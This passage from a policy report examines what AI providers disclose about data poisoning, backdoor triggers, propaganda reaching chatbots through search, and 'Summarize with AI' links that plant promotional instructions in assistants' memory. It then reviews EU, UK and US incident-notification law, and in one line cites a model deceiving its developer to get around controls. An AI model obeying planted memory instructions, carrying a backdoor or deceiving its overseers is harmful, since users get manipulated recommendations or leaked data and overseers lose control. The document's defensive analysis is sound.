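Their own 5% figure is less solid than 416 answers would suggest, because they put the same 13 questions to each chatbot eight times, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. The figure is also an average across chatbots that differed widely. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers, or 8%, but 28 of those came from Copilot, more than a quarter of its answers. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim.

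Neither study shows that the network's content got into any model's training data. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, so they could find and repeat a new Pravda article without any change to the model. The team thinks this is what usually happened. The chatbots cited Pravda sites only in response to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published little, a situation known as a "data void". Sadeghi and Blachez refer to retrieved data, search results and web crawlers together, so their word "infected" could mean that the content reached the chatbots through training or through search.

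Someone may also fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues concede this but doubt that it explains their results, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk and does not concentrate on neglected subjects. Lawfare similarly distinguishes chatbots that pick up a widely copied falsehood by accident from deliberate attempts to corrupt them. However, the publisher's intent does not establish how a falsehood reached the chatbot, which the provider needs to know before it can fix the problem.

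A provider could look for the source of a false answer by asking the same questions with web search off and then on. If the false answer disappears without search, the provider can stop its product from using the sites, perhaps within a day. If it remains, it may come from the training data, or the model may have made it up. Until somebody publishes that comparison, the Pravda case is decent evidence of a problem with search results but weak evidence of poisoned training data.

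For search results, at least, some engines show a warning banner when a query returns few reliable sources, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing the warning on to chatbots that use those engines. A user who sees it can check the claim elsewhere before repeating it.

### What providers report about their own models

Anthropic is open about the general danger. Its post on the 250-document experiment explains that models like Claude learn from enormous amounts of public text, including personal websites and blogs, so anyone can write something that ends up in the training data. The results in the post come from research models, and Anthropic reports no backdoor test on Claude in it. Claude users can learn from the post that poisoning is possible, but not whether Anthropic has checked for it in the product they use.

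The training data chapter in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does not mention poisoning. OpenAI may screen its data and test for backdoors without reporting either, or it may do neither. Google's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro is about four areas of severe risk, so it is unlikely to show whether Google guards against poisoning.

Readers can easily mistake "not reported" for "not tested", and providers could prevent this with a sentence in each system card.

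| What the card contains | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing about backdoors | The provider has not reported a test there. It may have run one |
| A statement that the provider did not test | Good results on other tests say nothing about backdoors |
| A description of the tests, with no backdoor found | Those methods found nothing. An untested trigger could still exist |
| A report that the provider removed poisoned documents before training | The filters caught some poison. What they missed is unknown |
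| A report of a backdoor in a named version | Customers can find out where they used that version |

The difference between the first two rows affects what a hospital can do when choosing a model. If the model card doesn't mention data poisoning, the hospital can ask the provider for unpublished results. If the provider says it did not test for poisoning, the hospital can commission its own tests, restrict what the model may do, or buy a different model.

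### Why nobody can certify that a model is clean

Prompt injection tests include the attack, so even a result of zero, like Opus 5's in the browser, puts a rough limit on the failure rate for attacks of that kind. Someone testing for a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, so the test may never include it. A million normal answers to ordinary prompts would be almost no evidence of how the model responds to a phrase that none of those prompts contained.

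Hu and colleagues' results show that a backdoor can be hard to detect. Their poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks. On general ability tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so those scores gave no reason to avoid the poisoned models.

Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. If the trigger is five tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000^5, or 3.2 × 10^26, possible sequences. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten billion years.

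Testers can do better than that by guessing what an attacker would choose. The company-name trigger worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so a tester who tried that company's name would have had a good chance of finding the trigger. The tester would also have to recognise the result as harmful, which is easy with gibberish but much harder if a coding assistant has learned to leave a subtle weakness in the programs it writes. Hu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can plant that behaviour as durably.

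Filtering the data before training can't provide certainty either. Hu and colleagues tested poisoned documents that imitated conversations and others that stated a false rule in ordinary prose. The prose documents are harder for a filter to spot, and they also worked far better. On the largest model, with the company-name trigger, they succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. If a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, a filter that catches 99% of a large batch may still let too many through.

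A provider that finds a backdoor has to decide when to disclose the trigger. If it publishes immediately, attackers could use the trigger before the provider finishes retraining the model, which takes time for a large one. On its own servers, the provider could block a rare trigger first and publish afterwards, but it can't do this for copies that other people have downloaded. If the trigger is an ordinary company name, blocking it would break legitimate work, so the safer course might be to withdraw the model or return customers to an older version, provided that version wasn't trained on the same poisoned text.

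Ordinary users can do little about the model itself, but they can limit the damage an agent does. Hu and colleagues argue that since "clean data cannot be guaranteed", developers should focus on what the agent is allowed to do. They recommend keeping it in a sandbox, giving it as few privileges as possible, and asking a person to approve high-risk commands. Most of this is also standard advice on prompt injection, so a provider doesn't need a separate poisoning warning for agent users, as long as its existing advice covers commands the agent comes up with by itself.

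### What a provider could truthfully disclose

No provider can support the claim that its model contains no backdoors, but it can describe where its training data came from and what it did to check the data. Graf and colleagues suggest several measures that would be easy to report. A provider could remove readers' comments from web pages, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, or compare copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. Unlike "We use high-quality data," the statement "We remove readers' comments before training" is specific enough for a regulator to check and a researcher to ask about.

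Disclosing more detail may help attackers. Developers of open training datasets publish their exact sources and filtering software, and Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could use these to prepare text that gets past the filters. Nobody has measured how much this would help. Publishing this information also lets outsiders search the data for poison, which they cannot do with a commercial provider's private collection. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the types of source, the collection dates and the checks, while keeping the exact filter settings private.

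The provider could also promise what it will do if it finds poisoned data that changes how a model behaves. A useful promise would commit it to naming the affected versions, notifying customers within a fixed number of days, and explaining whether it will retrain, withdraw or restrict the model. This would help deployers most, because they could decide what to check based on how they had used the model. A bank that had used an affected version to write software could review that code, while a bank that had used it only to tidy up meeting notes could probably leave the notes as they are.

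Software companies already have a format for some of this. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components inside a program, including those from other companies. When someone finds a flaw in a component, customers can check the list to see whether they are affected. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting where 12 participants from six US government agencies discussed their experience with SBOMs. One participant found that with an SBOM they no longer had to reanalyse a whole program for every new version.

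A provider could list the web archives used to train a model and their dates, the licensed and public datasets, any text generated by another model, and the model it was built on. The EU's public summary of training content includes some of this information. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a lack of transparency about where training data come from makes the security risks worse, and they list tracing the data's origins as an open research problem.

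The list would be most useful for fine-tuning data and base models. If researchers discovered poison in a public set of 50,000 example conversations, every company with that dataset on its list would know to investigate. An entry such as "Common Crawl, December 2025" is much less informative because it covers an enormous number of pages, and the poison could be in only a few hundred of them. Even when the list identifies the poisoned dataset, removing its effects from a trained model is harder than replacing a faulty software component.

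The officials' experience with software also suggests what would go wrong. Different tools produced different lists for the same program, some suppliers handed over only partial lists, and the data was often poor. Participants wanted suppliers to mark what they had left out, so that readers could see the "known unknowns". A model provider could do the same by listing a confidential dataset as "licensed text, supplier withheld", with its size and the checks it went through. A deployer could then ask about that dataset when a poisoned source is reported.

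## Companies that plant instructions in an assistant's saved memory

A planted memory is much easier to find than poisoned training data because it is usually a sentence or two in one user's settings, where that user can read and delete it. But few users have a reason to look there, and a planted entry can look like something they once told the assistant.

Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that ordinary businesses were trying to plant instructions in assistants' saved memory to promote themselves, a practice its security researchers call "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

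### How the "Summarize with AI" buttons work

Some websites put a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles. The button links to an AI assistant, and the link's address contains a request that the assistant's site copies into the user's message box. A legitimate request is only for a summary, but Microsoft found buttons whose links also included instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or to recommend it first in future. The user gets the summary, and the assistant may save the added instruction as a preference.

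The most aggressive requests contained full marketing copy, including product features. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a company that sells security products.

Microsoft demonstrated the technique with an invented productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reproduces the screenshots. After one click, a new entry dated 29 January 2026 appeared under "Interests" in the assistant's list of memories. It recorded the website as the user's preferred source of productivity advice, although the user had expressed no such preference.

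These links bypass the labels that mark web pages as outside content, because a prefilled request arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft says one of Copilot's protections is that it separates user instructions from external content, but this offers little protection when the outsider's words are in the user's message box. An attacker could also hide a memory instruction in an email or document, or persuade someone to paste it, though the trend Microsoft observed involved links.

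Users can at least see the request, because it appears in the message box and stays in the chat. But someone who clicks a button instead of reading an article is unlikely to read the request carefully.

### What Microsoft counted

The researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. They list link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Their screenshots include a real website with buttons for all five and for Google AI. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs almost no technical skill to add one.

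The study did not measure how often an assistant saved the planted memory. Microsoft says only that success varied between assistants and changed over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours that people had reported in Copilot. It does not report how many people clicked, how many accounts contain a planted memory, or whether anyone bought something as a result. The post's opening story, in which a finance chief spends millions based on a planted recommendation, is hypothetical.

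The sample came from email and probably missed many buttons that exist only on websites, so it can't show how common the practice is, although Microsoft calls it "already widespread". Microsoft also sells the Defender products that it recommends in the post for finding these links. The study is good evidence that companies are trying to plant memories, but not of how often they succeed.

### How a memory loses its source

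*Hidden in Memory*, a study of delayed memory poisoning, sets out how an assistant saves and reuses information. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a user's input U consists of a question q and any material d that the user attaches or links to. The assistant has a store of memories M, and a writing step W decides what to add to it:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later conversation with a new input U′, a retrieval step R picks out relevant memories and the model G produces the answer y:

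y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The second formula does not include the original input U. The model has only what W wrote from it, so if W did not record where a memory came from, the model can't take the source into account. With the "Summarize with AI" buttons, the company's instruction is in q, which normally contains the user's own words. A record that only distinguished q from d would wrongly name the user as the source. The record would also have to show that a link had supplied the text.

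The problem gets worse when an agent uses a language model to condense conversations into short notes, as many do. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a planted instruction can survive this step while its suspicious wording and its source disappear. The agent may later treat the note as part of the user's history, or even as a confirmation from the user. The paper proposes storing each memory's source, trust level and history of changes, and checking them before the agent acts. A memory that came from a link might then influence a list of suggestions but could not authorise a payment.

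Providers also can't easily identify planted memories by their content. A café owner may want her assistant to remember a favourite supplier, and a planted preference can use exactly the same words. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) reports that the technique works because AI systems can't tell genuine preferences from planted ones. Filtering for known criminals won't help much either, because every company in Microsoft's sample was a real business.

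A planted memory changes what a provider has to disclose because it affects one account, perhaps for years, while settings-screen warnings and security advisories address everyone who uses a product. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that saved memories last until the user deletes them. Microsoft's advice to administrators says that Copilot's saved memories remain even if an employer automatically deletes chats after three months. Only a notice about the particular memory would tell the user what to remove.

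### What four assistants show their users

The providers' help pages describe better tools for deleting memories than for finding out where they came from.

| Assistant | Notice when it saves something | Clues to the origin | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Memory updated" for some saved memories; none described for memory built in the background | "Sources" under some answers can include a saved memory, past chat, file or email | Delete the saved memory and the chat it came from |
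| Copilot, work accounts | "Memory updated" after a request to remember something | None described for saved memories | Delete the memory; turn off chat-history personalisation to remove inferred details |
| Gemini | None described | "Your saved info" usually appears under an answer that used it | Delete the entry; also delete chats that contain the information |
| Claude | Only for sensitive topics, if the user has allowed Claude to save them | Links to past chats that Claude refers to; none described for saved topics | Delete the topic; deleting the chat is not enough |

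ChatGPT has improved most at showing where memories come from. When OpenAI introduced memory, it said that memories were not linked to specific conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now describes "Sources", which users can open below some answers to see what personal information contributed to them. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor, and that the separate memory summary may omit details. A user who finds nothing suspicious in either therefore can't rule out a planted instruction.

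Notifying users when ChatGPT saves a memory has become harder. Popular Science describes a "Memory updated" message that users can click to see what ChatGPT has saved. But OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) announced a system that builds memory in the background from many conversations, without needing an explicit request, so there may be no single moment when a notice would make sense. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a software vendor's guide, says ChatGPT rarely confirms that it has saved something.

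Claude has the clearest list of saved memories. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says users can open, edit or delete each topic Claude has saved. Claude saves topics by itself during a chat, but it shows a notice only for subjects such as health or religion, so users would not see one for a favourite supplier. Anthropic could extend this notice to anything a link asks Claude to remember.

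Under Claude's older memory system, deleting a suspicious chat also removed its contents from Claude's summary of the user, but in the new one the saved topics remain. Since August 2026, Claude has also shared its memory with Cowork tasks that run in the cloud, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. A preference planted during a chat could therefore affect a budget that Cowork prepares later.

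Microsoft's help pages differ on how Copilot saves memories at work. Microsoft says on one page that Copilot asks before saving information that seems important, and on another that it saves key information automatically. A prefilled request to remember a company looks like an explicit instruction from the user, so Copilot might save it without asking, whichever page is correct.

Employers can only partly investigate. Microsoft supplies search queries that find suspicious links in email and Teams messages, and some customers can also see who clicked. Administrators can also search employees' saved memories. But Microsoft says that its audit log does not record changes to memory, and that administrators cannot restrict what Copilot saves. An investigator who found both a click and a suspicious memory would have to infer that the click led to the memory.

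Gemini users can view and edit what they have asked it to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that the "Your saved info" label sometimes appears by mistake. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* reports that Google has since replaced "Personal context" with "Personal Intelligence", so the menu names may differ from those on Google's page.

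Google's "Try without personalization" option in Personal Intelligence may be the most useful control for a suspicious user. It produces the answer again without the user's personal information. If a supplier drops from first place to fifth in the new answer, the user has a good reason to check their saved memories. ChatGPT users can make the same comparison in a temporary chat if they select "Unpersonalized" before it starts. Copilot's temporary chats also ignore memory, and Claude users can pause memory. Asking more than once makes the comparison more reliable, because answers vary between attempts even when personalization hasn't changed.

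### A café owner and a planted supplier

Suppose that in March a café owner reads a packaging company's article about compostable cups and clicks its "Summarize with AI" button. The assistant summarises the article and saves a note that she prefers this company for packaging. In May she asks the assistant to recommend a supplier. It compares three and ranks that company first, giving plausible reasons.

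She orders 2,000 cups a month at 14p each, although another supplier sells similar ones for 11p. The planted preference costs her £60 a month, or £360 for the six orders from May to October.

A notice on 3 March could have prevented all of this if it had shown her the saved sentence and that it came from a link. She had never bought anything from the company, so she would have known the sentence was wrong and could have deleted it in a few seconds. A notice that read only "Memory updated" would have helped much less, since she was reading about cups and had no reason to click on it.

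The assistant would be safer if it asked the user before saving anything requested through a link. The provider's site fills the message box from the link, so the provider can know that the user did not type the words. The provider could even refuse to save memories from prefilled requests. Users would lose very little, because anyone who wants the assistant to remember a company can type the request. This rule would not stop instructions hidden in a document or email, but it would stop those sent through the buttons without requiring a model to judge which companies are honest.

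A record of where the memory came from would have helped her in May. She could have opened the memory next to the recommendation and read that it came from a link on the supplier's website on 3 March. She could then have deleted the memory and the chat, and asked again. Without the record, she would see only that she "prefers" the company and might assume she had once said so. But she would have had to open the record, and a reasonable recommendation gives her little reason to.

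An alert would reach her even if she suspected nothing. Suppose researchers identify the company's buttons in late July, after her third order, and the provider writes to everyone who has a memory saved through one of them. She has already overpaid by £180, but she can delete the memory, get another quote and avoid overpaying the other £180. The alert would need to include the date she clicked the button, so that she could reconsider any other packaging advice she had received since.

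The provider could send that alert to the right users only if it had kept a record of where each memory came from. Otherwise it would have to search for every memory that mentions the company. It would then alarm customers who had asked the assistant to remember their supplier, and it could miss memories that praised the company's products without naming it.

Microsoft's post could not have served as this alert. It doesn't name the 31 companies, so readers can't search their saved memories for them. Its general advice is to check where links lead, delete unfamiliar memories and consider resetting memory after clicking a questionable link. A reset also deletes everything the user wanted the assistant to remember. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but the same model would write the explanation using the same memory, so the café owner might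 get a longer list of the supplier's advantages.

There are fair reasons not to name the companies. Some may have installed a website plugin without understanding what its buttons did, and Microsoft had not shown how often the buttons worked. A provider can still alert the affected users privately. It can tell the café owner, without accusing the supplier of anything, that on 3 March a link on the supplier's website gave her assistant an instruction to remember the company.

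## What the law requires providers to tell users

The café owner would probably have no legal right to that alert. European data protection law treats an unauthorised change to someone's personal data as a possible breach, so a planted memory might qualify. But a company must tell the person only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, and overpaying for cups is unlikely to count as high risk.

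Other duties have similar limits. Most begin only after an attack, and several require providers to tell a regulator but not users. None of the laws discussed here requires a provider to publish how often prompt injection works on its products.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's most relevant rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people for credit or act as safety components in medical devices. An assistant that summarises email is not normally one of them. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full security rule for high-risk systems, which requires providers to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article explicitly lists data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components used in a model. A hidden instruction that changes an answer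 also fits the general description, although the article doesn't use the term "prompt injection".

Article 15 is mainly about how providers build a system, while Article 13 covers what they tell deployers. The instructions for use must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. A company that buys a CV-screening tool should therefore learn from the instructions whether hidden text in a CV can change the ranking, but the job applicants have no right to those instructions.

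Neither article specifies what test results a system must achieve. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws on machine-learning research to examine how hard the security rules will be to apply. It is meant to help the people now writing standards and benchmarks. Until those exist, two providers could test in very different ways and both claim to comply.

Deployers cannot rely on either article yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date, such as a hiring tool launched in November 2027, is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public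 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The dates for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have not changed. Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover how the provider obtained and filtered its training data and what it did to detect unsuitable sources, so the AI Office can ask about poisoning checks that system cards leave out. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version.

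The public receives only a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, providers list the main types of data and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A reader could learn from this whether a large site was used, but not whether the data included a few hundred comments planted on small sites. The template does not cover tests for backdoors.

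Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Providers must carry out adversarial testing, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They do not have to publish the tests or tell users about the incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
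- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A leaked inbox could fit only the fundamental-rights category, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. Read literally, the definition has no minimum number of victims, but a provider could reasonably argue that a single leaked email does not belong on the same list as a death or a disabled power grid.

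The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to make a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can address all four without publishing anything about how its assistant handles emails from strangers.

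### Chatbots, phone apps and coding tools under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closer to requiring the notices that users were missing in the cases above. It applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most duties fall on the "manufacturer", the company that markets the product under its own name. Whether the Act covers an AI product depends largely on where the product's software runs. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, summarises the Commission's July 2026 guidance on this point. The guidance is not binding, but regulators are likely to follow it.

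| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that people use only in a web browser | Generally not | The software runs on the provider's servers |
| Chatbot app on a phone | Yes | The user installs it |
| Browser extension, such as Claude in Chrome | Yes | It runs on the user's device |
| Coding tool on a developer's computer, such as Claude Code | Yes, if supplied commercially | The developer installs it |
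| Coding agent that runs entirely on the provider's servers | Generally not | The customer only accesses it remotely |

The Cyber Resilience Act treats a remote service as part of a phone app if the app's manufacturer developed the service and the app cannot perform one of its functions without it. A chatbot app can do almost nothing without the model on the provider's servers, so the Act very likely covers those servers as far as the app uses them. It may not cover the same servers when someone uses the chatbot in a browser. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) make the same distinction between standalone online services and remote processing that a product needs.

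A single flaw could therefore create a duty to notify one customer but not another, even though the same model leaked both their emails. Most large providers offer an app as well as a website, so they cannot ignore the Act, but they could notify only the people who installed the app.

Duties also shift when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a start-up sells an email app that sends each request to a large provider's model. The Act treats the start-up as the manufacturer but excludes the model, because it is a cloud service developed outside the start-up's responsibility. Users would hear from the start-up, which may not know why the model followed the attacker's instructions.

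Free software can still count as commercial. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), even free open-source software can come under the full rules if the company uses it to make money from other products or services. A free coding tool that works only with the provider's paid model might well meet that test.

Other security laws may still apply to products outside the Act. According to the Act's preamble, NIS 2, a separate EU directive on network security, applies to cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies. NIS 2 has its own requirements for reporting incidents, mostly to authorities, and requires companies to notify customers in narrower circumstances.

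### When a manufacturer must tell users about an attack

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and Jones Day (2026) notes that they include products already on the market. Most of the Act's other rules begin on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must report when it learns of an "actively exploited vulnerability" in its product or a severe incident affecting the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

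1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware.
2. A full notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security response team and, except in special circumstances, simultaneously to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

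Article 14(8), in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, separately requires the manufacturer to inform "the impacted users" and "where appropriate all users", and to tell them any steps they need to take to limit the harm. It sets no deadline in hours, but if the manufacturer does not inform users in a timely manner, the national response team may do so itself. The duty does not necessarily require a public announcement. Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026), a compliance company's guide, says the draft guidance of March 2026 called for a proportionate approach based on risk.

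This rule applies narrowly, because a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not count. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a flaw that the manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits it does not have to go through this process either. If nobody had exploited EchoLeak, as Microsoft says, this rule would not have required the company to tell anyone about it.

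Manufacturers also have to report only once they know about the exploitation. Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, but the Act does not make companies search through their old products. Under the Commission's test, a manufacturer knows once an initial assessment has established the exploitation with reasonable certainty. When the reporting platform opened, it did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A regulator who suspects a late report will have to rely largely on the company's own records.

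This is a particular problem for prompt injection because a request that leaks data can look like an ordinary web visit. A provider could honestly not know about attacks for months, and a provider that kept few records would have less to report.

It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability. The Act's definition covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to follow stray instructions is plainly a susceptibility. But manufacturers do not have to report a vulnerability if they knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. If all prompt injection were one vulnerability, a provider could claim to have known about it for years and never report another case. It makes more sense to count each attack route separately, as the CVE system does. An email that makes an assistant leak data through an image address would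 then be one reportable flaw.

The duty to report severe incidents would partly close that gap. According to Sorena AI, an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it leads, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on the user's systems. There is no minimum number of victims, so a leak from one person's inbox could qualify if it contained, say, medical results.

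Companies have a lighter duty for flaws in somebody else's tool that they include in their own product. They must report such a flaw only if an attacker has exploited it in that product. Red Hat, which shipped an affected version of Claude Code, would not have had to report the Hugging Face flaw merely because its product contained it.

From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to publish a description of each flaw they fix once a security update is available, including the products affected, the flaw's severity and what users should do. This applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw, although a manufacturer may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too risky. Assuming Anthropic's code-review tool counts as a commercial product, a change to its documentation would hardly have been enough notice of the tool's flaw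 under this rule. Manufacturers will also have to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. For an agent that reads email, those would very likely include prompt injection.

### Personal data breaches under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the broadest of these laws for people whose data has already leaked. It applies whether the product runs in a browser or on a phone, and whether the cause was a prompt injection or a lost laptop. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An injection that makes an assistant send somebody's emails to a stranger fits that definition, even if only one person is affected.

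The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to create a risk for people. If the risk is likely to be high, the controller must also tell the people affected, without undue delay and in plain language. The notice must explain what happened, the likely consequences, what the controller is doing about it and whom to contact. A leak of a whole mailbox will usually be high-risk because an inbox can contain password resets, bank statements and letters from a doctor, but a leak of one message about a lunch booking usually will not be.

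On a personal account, the provider is normally the controller. On a work account, the controller is usually the employer, and the provider is a "processor" acting on the employer's instructions. The provider then has to tell the employer about a breach without undue delay. The employer decides whether to notify staff, so an employee may hear nothing from the company whose assistant leaked the emails.

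The people who wrote the emails have rights too. A friend who sent the user news of an illness is as much a victim as the user, and probably doesn't know that an assistant was reading the message. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

These rules may change. In 2026 EU governments were negotiating amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR and a single entry point for incident reports, according to a Council of the EU note. The Commission had proposed extending the deadline for reporting a breach to the authority to 96 hours, and requiring a report only if the breach is high-risk. Neither change would remove the duty to tell people when a breach puts them at high risk.

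### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models. Its incident reports are about disasters. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident, and an injection that leaks one person's email fits none of them:

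- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury. The email attacker never touches the weights.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. An attacker has arguably taken control of the assistant, but nobody is physically hurt.
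- The model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In a prompt injection, the attacker deceives the model.

Greater scale makes little difference. If each leaked inbox caused $10,000 in losses, a single attack would need more than 100,000 victims to pass $1 billion. It would also have to involve one of the kinds of dangerous conduct the law lists.

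SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report, which can be part of a system card, when they launch a new frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but developers don't have to include prompt injection results.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposes no incident-reporting duty in December 2026. The final version largely follows California's definitions but gives large developers only 72 hours to report incidents to the state. The inbox leak still isn't the kind of incident the law covers, so the shorter deadline won't help the inbox's owner.

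Americans are more likely to hear about a leak through older state laws on data breaches. California's law requires companies to notify residents within 30 days if an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted data, such as a name together with a medical record, or the login details for an online account. The law might not cover a leaked email about someone's divorce.

### The UK's voluntary code

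In January 2025 the UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later a European standard, EN 304 223. The code is voluntary, and so is the standard unless a contract or law requires it.

Under Principle 10 of the code, the operator of an AI system is to explain to end-users, in an accessible way, how it uses and stores their data. The operator is also to give guidance on appropriate use, including the system's limits and possible failures, and to tell users proactively about security-relevant updates and explain them clearly. Developers and operators should help users contain the damage during and after a security incident. The code uses "shall" for guidance and updates but only "should" for help with incidents.

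The advice on updates applies even without proof of an attack, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's current reporting duties, and it also covers cloud chatbots. A provider that followed it would tell users when it had fixed a flaw like the Grok leak, even if only researchers had ever exploited it. For data poisoning, developers who train on public data should, under the code, record where and when they obtained it. Users don't receive this record, but it would help developers trace a poisoned source later.

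The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. When personal data leaks, it imposes the same 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator and the same duty to notify people at high risk.

### Who owes what, and when

| Rule | Who owes the duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Supplying the system | Deployers | With the system | No; December 2027 or August 2028 |
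| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | AI Office on request; companies building on the model; the public, for the training summary | From release | Yes; older models have until August 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes |
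| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of covered products | Active exploitation or severe incident | National response team and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report; none in hours for users | Yes |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Controllers | Personal data breach | Data protection authority; people at high risk | 72 hours; without undue delay for people | Yes |
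| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | New York State | 72 hours | No; January 2027 |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Organisations that adopt them | Supply, security updates and incidents | End-users | None fixed | Voluntary |

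### An injection that leaks 500 mailboxes

Suppose a provider offers an email assistant through a website and a phone app. An attacker sends messages containing hidden instructions, and the assistant copies 500 users' mailboxes to the attacker's server. Of these users, 300 live in various EU countries, 80 in the UK and 120 in the United States. Of the 300 in the EU, 200 use the app and 100 use only the website, and 60 of the 300 have work accounts. The provider confirms the attack at 9am on Monday 7 December 2026 and repairs the flaw on Wednesday.

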